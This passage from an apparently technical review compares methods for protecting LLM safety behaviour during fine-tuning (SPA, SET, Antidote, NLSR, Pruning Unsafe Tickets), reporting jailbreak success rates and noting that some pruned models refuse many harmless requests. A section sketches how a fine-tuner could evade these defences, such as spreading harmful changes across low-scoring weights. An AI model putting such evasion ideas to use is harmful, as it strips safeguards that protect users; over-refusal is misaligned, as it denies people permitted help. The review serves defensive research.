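| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing helped noticeably only with ten examples. Even that benefit may have little to do with which weights were frozen, because there was no comparison with freezing a random 67% of the weights.

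*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* reports a far better result. In Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), Qi and colleagues rank weights by ESI, their score based on a judge model's assessment of the replies, and train only the 10% with the lowest scores. They fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen chat models on news classification, medical questions and school mathematics.

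The abstract reports a loss of safety within 1%. The detailed results are slightly worse, though still good. With SPA, the attack success rate rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points on HarmBench and by 1.7 to 2.0 points on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. When Qi and colleagues trained a random 10% of the weights, it rose by 9 to 11 points and 15 to 18 points. So it mattered which weights were trained, as well as how many. SPA also didn't visibly reduce performance on the new tasks. Llama3-8B's accuracy on news classification rose from 78.0% to 90.5% with SPA and to 89.8% with random weights.

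The two experiments differ in so many ways that they don't contradict each other.

| | Wei and colleagues | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Importance for refusals | ESI |
| Share of weights frozen | Up to 67% | 90% |
| Training data | Up to 100 general instructions | Three specific tasks |
| Successful attack | Reply without a refusal phrase | Full compliance, as judged by GPT-4o |
| Comparison | Nothing frozen | Random 90% frozen |

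The training data probably account for much of the gap. Each Alpaca example pairs an instruction with an answer that carries it out, which trains the model to comply much more than sorting news articles by topic does. SPA's stricter definition of success also lowers its figures, because replies that give a criminal only partial help don't count.

The share of frozen weights and the score matter too, for a reason that follows from the mathematics. Let $S$ be the safety of the model's replies, $g_k$ its slope with respect to weight $k$, and $T$ the set of weights that remain trainable. For small changes $\Delta w_k$,

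$$|\Delta S| \;\lesssim\; \sum_{k \in T} |g_k|\,|\Delta w_k|$$

If each weight moves by about the typical amount that ESI assumes, the right-hand side is the sum of the ESI scores of the trained weights. Training only the lowest-scoring 10% gives the smallest possible sum for that number of weights. The limit weakens as training continues, because the slopes change when the weights move. The most informative next experiment would be to apply SPA to the Alpaca data on which the earlier attempt failed.

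### Training only the highest-scoring weights

Qi and colleagues also use the ranking in the opposite direction. Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET) takes a model without safety training and trains only the 1% of weights with the highest ESI, for 100 iterations, on safe replies to harmful requests. One training set contained plain refusals, and the other contained reasoning about why a request is harmful.

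With the plain refusals, the attack success rate of Llama3-8B on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% of the weights lowered it only to 32.7%, and the best competing method reached 13.6%. The result also held for two Qwen models. The paper's comparison of different shares of weights gives 9.1% for what seems to be the same Llama experiment, which is still far below the random result.

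Qi and colleagues report that SET preserves the model's original performance. Training only on refusals risks making the model refuse harmless requests too, which the attack success rate does not measure.

### Antidote: removing weights after fine-tuning

When a company fine-tunes models for customers, a customer may deliberately mix harmful examples into the training data. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) found in *Antidote* that existing defences tended to fail when fine-tuning used a high learning rate or many passes through the data. They therefore designed a repair that starts only after fine-tuning.

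The provider computes Wanda scores on 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. This takes a few minutes and adds about 2% to the total running time. In the main test, Llama-2-7B received its own safety training and was then fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with 20% harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. A moderation model flagged 79.4% of the replies to 1,000 new harmful requests without pruning and 64.6% with it, while accuracy on the reviews fell from 95.2% to 93.4%.

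After Antidote, the model still answered almost two thirds of harmful requests, so it was hardly safe. This is partly because even fine-tuning on clean data left a harmful score of 52.3%. Relative to that baseline, Antidote reversed a little over half of the increase caused by the harmful examples.

Accuracy fell more on other tasks. It dropped from 92.7% to 88.0% on news classification and from 21.9% to 16.1% on school mathematics, even though Huang and colleagues removed a smaller share of the weights for mathematics. Removing more weights on the review task lowered the harmful score to 57.0%, but it also lowered accuracy to 80.1%.

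It is surprising that the model survives the repair, because Llama-2-7B-chat performed no better than chance when Wei and colleagues removed just the top 1% of weights by Wanda score. Huang and colleagues report removing 20% of the weights, although their comparison of different shares lists the same result under 10%. Their use of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices, may explain why the model survived. If they pruned only the extra matrices, the original model stayed intact, but the method's formulas don't specify whether they did.

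### NLSR: restoring weights from a safer model

Instead of setting damaged weights to zero, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, replace them with values from a safer copy of the model. The method needs no further training and has three steps:

1. Build the reference model. Starting from a version trained on example replies, with weights $W_0$, and a version further trained on preferences, with weights $W_a$, the method continues in the same direction: $W_e = (1+\beta)W_a - \beta W_0$. With the chosen $\beta = 0.9$, a weight that preference training moved from 0.2 to 0.3 becomes 0.39.
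2. Select the safety-critical weights, by default 20%. Yi and colleagues simplify each matrix so that it keeps only the output directions that matter most on safety data, much as ActSVD does, and choose the largest weights in the result.
3. Compare these weights with those of the fine-tuned model, layer by layer. Layers that differ most from the reference are the most likely to receive its values.

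On Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on 1,000 film-review examples of which 1% to 30% were harmful, the method lowered the average harmful score from 61.1% to 22.8% and kept accuracy on the reviews at about 95%. Another method had the next lowest harmful score, 49.8%, but cut accuracy to 65%. The first method worked less well on Qwen2-7B, where it lowered the harmful score from 56.3% to 36.4%.

These figures are much better than Antidote's, but the original models, the fine-tuning and the share of harmful data all differed. NLSR also needs a good reference model. When the original safety training used example replies but no preference data, NLSR lowered the harmful score only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

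Much of NLSR's improvement comes from using a reference model that is safer than the original. On news classification, restoring weights from the ordinary safety-trained model lowered the harmful score from 55.7% to 44.4%, while restoring them from the version with exaggerated safety lowered it to 29.9%. So NLSR partly undoes the damage from fine-tuning and partly adds safety that the model did not have before.

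### Pruning Unsafe Tickets

Some chat models answer harmful requests even without further fine-tuning. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues try to remove the weights behind such answers. They collect safe and unsafe replies from the model itself, then divide each weight's Wanda score on the unsafe replies by its score on the safe ones. As in ConceptPrune, the weight's size cancels, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. All the weights attached to one input therefore have nearly the same ratio. In effect, the method removes most or all of a matrix's weights for inputs that are stronger during unsafe replies.

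The method prunes one matrix at a time. It removes 10% of that matrix's weights, recomputes the scores, and repeats until it has removed about 3% of the model. A greedy version always prunes the matrix with the highest score. A slower version, beam search, keeps five candidate models at each step and compares how well they predict safe and unsafe replies.

| Mistral-7B | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness (1 to 10) |
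|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% removed in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy search | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The pruned model refused twice as many harmless requests, and its usefulness fell by almost a full point, although the abstract describes the loss of utility as minimal. These requests look harmful at first sight, so the refusal rate on everyday requests should be lower. The one-pass version failed, which is consistent with the general weakness of one-shot scores.

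The success rates of four automated jailbreak attacks also fell, from 46–54% to 0.7–22%. Si and colleagues also repaired a version of Llama-3 that fine-tuning had made less safe. The share of its replies that were unsafe fell from 20.2% to 3.7%, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before, but its usefulness score dropped from 8.61 to 7.13.

Pruning barely changed the model's predictions of the words in harmful requests, which suggests that it could still understand them. The pruned model assigned a lower probability to the first word of an unsafe answer and a higher probability to the wording of a refusal. Refusals on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, so much of the safety gain comes from more refusals, as with B-TAP.

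### What could a determined fine-tuner do?

A customer of a fine-tuning service can only supply data, while the provider decides which weights to train and what to do with the model afterwards. Someone who has downloaded a model can train any weight, including frozen and pruned ones, so none of these methods protects a downloaded model against a person who wants to remove its safety behaviour.

Wei and colleagues and Qi and colleagues tested freezing only on harmless data. The provider of a hosted model could force customers to accept SPA's restrictions, but harmful data might defeat them. Low scores for individual weights offer little protection against someone who trains many of them for the same harmful purpose, because small effects can add up. For example, a million trainable weights might each be able to change the safety measure by one millionth. If training moves them in directions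 unrelated to safety, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about 0.001, but if harmful examples push every weight towards compliance, the total is 1.

Antidote and NLSR cover cases where up to 50% and 30% of the fine-tuning data, respectively, is harmful. The provider repairs the model after fine-tuning, so the customer can't respond to the repair. However, a customer who knows the method could try to prepare data that spreads the harmful change over low-scoring weights, and neither paper tests such an attack.

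*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* tests its pruned models against hostile prompts but not against later fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues needed only 30 harmful examples to restore much of what B-TAP had removed. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* removes far more weights than B-TAP, so its cuts might be harder to reverse, but about 97% of the model is still available for retraining.

### Does a successful repair confirm the location?

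An intervention can work even if the pruning score has not located safety, as Hase and colleagues found when editing facts. A better test is whether the intervention works much less well on other weights. The table gives the harmful score or attack success rate for a control selection of weights and for the intended one.

| Method | No intervention | Control selection | Intended selection |
|---|---|---|---|
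| Antidote | About 79% | 68.5% (scores from harmless data) | 67.4% (scores from harmful data) |
| NLSR | 56.6% | 46.1% (random) | 30.1% (SNIP), 31.4% (Wanda), 20.4% (own method) |
| SET on Llama3-8B | 41.2% | 32.7% (random) | 5.2% (ESI) |

Antidote's result is the clearest warning, because most of the repair comes from removing large or active weights and very little depends on finding weights specific to harm. Using harmful rather than harmless data made a difference of only about one point, though Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that harmful data are necessary. Wanda scores from the customer's data, with the harmful examples removed, produced roughly nine tenths of the benefit. In a related test, ranking by weight size alone gave a harmful score of 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for Wanda scores from 1,000 harmful examples.

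NLSR gives better evidence for the scores. Restoring weights chosen by SNIP or Wanda worked much better than restoring random ones. The two scores performed almost equally well, although Wanda took 122 seconds and SNIP took 387. Their selections overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Yi and colleagues take this agreement as support for the method, but the two scores share factors that would make them overlap anyway. The random control has the same weakness as in the noise test. A control closer to Antidote's would restore the weights that score highest on ordinary instructions.

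SET shows most clearly that the weights worth changing to make a model safer need not be the ones that already support safe behaviour. It works on base models, which have had no explicit safety training and so have no refusal mechanism from such training for the score to locate. Their high-scoring weights are those where a small change most affects how safe the replies are. Changing these weights is an efficient way to teach refusals, whether or not the trained model later depends on them.
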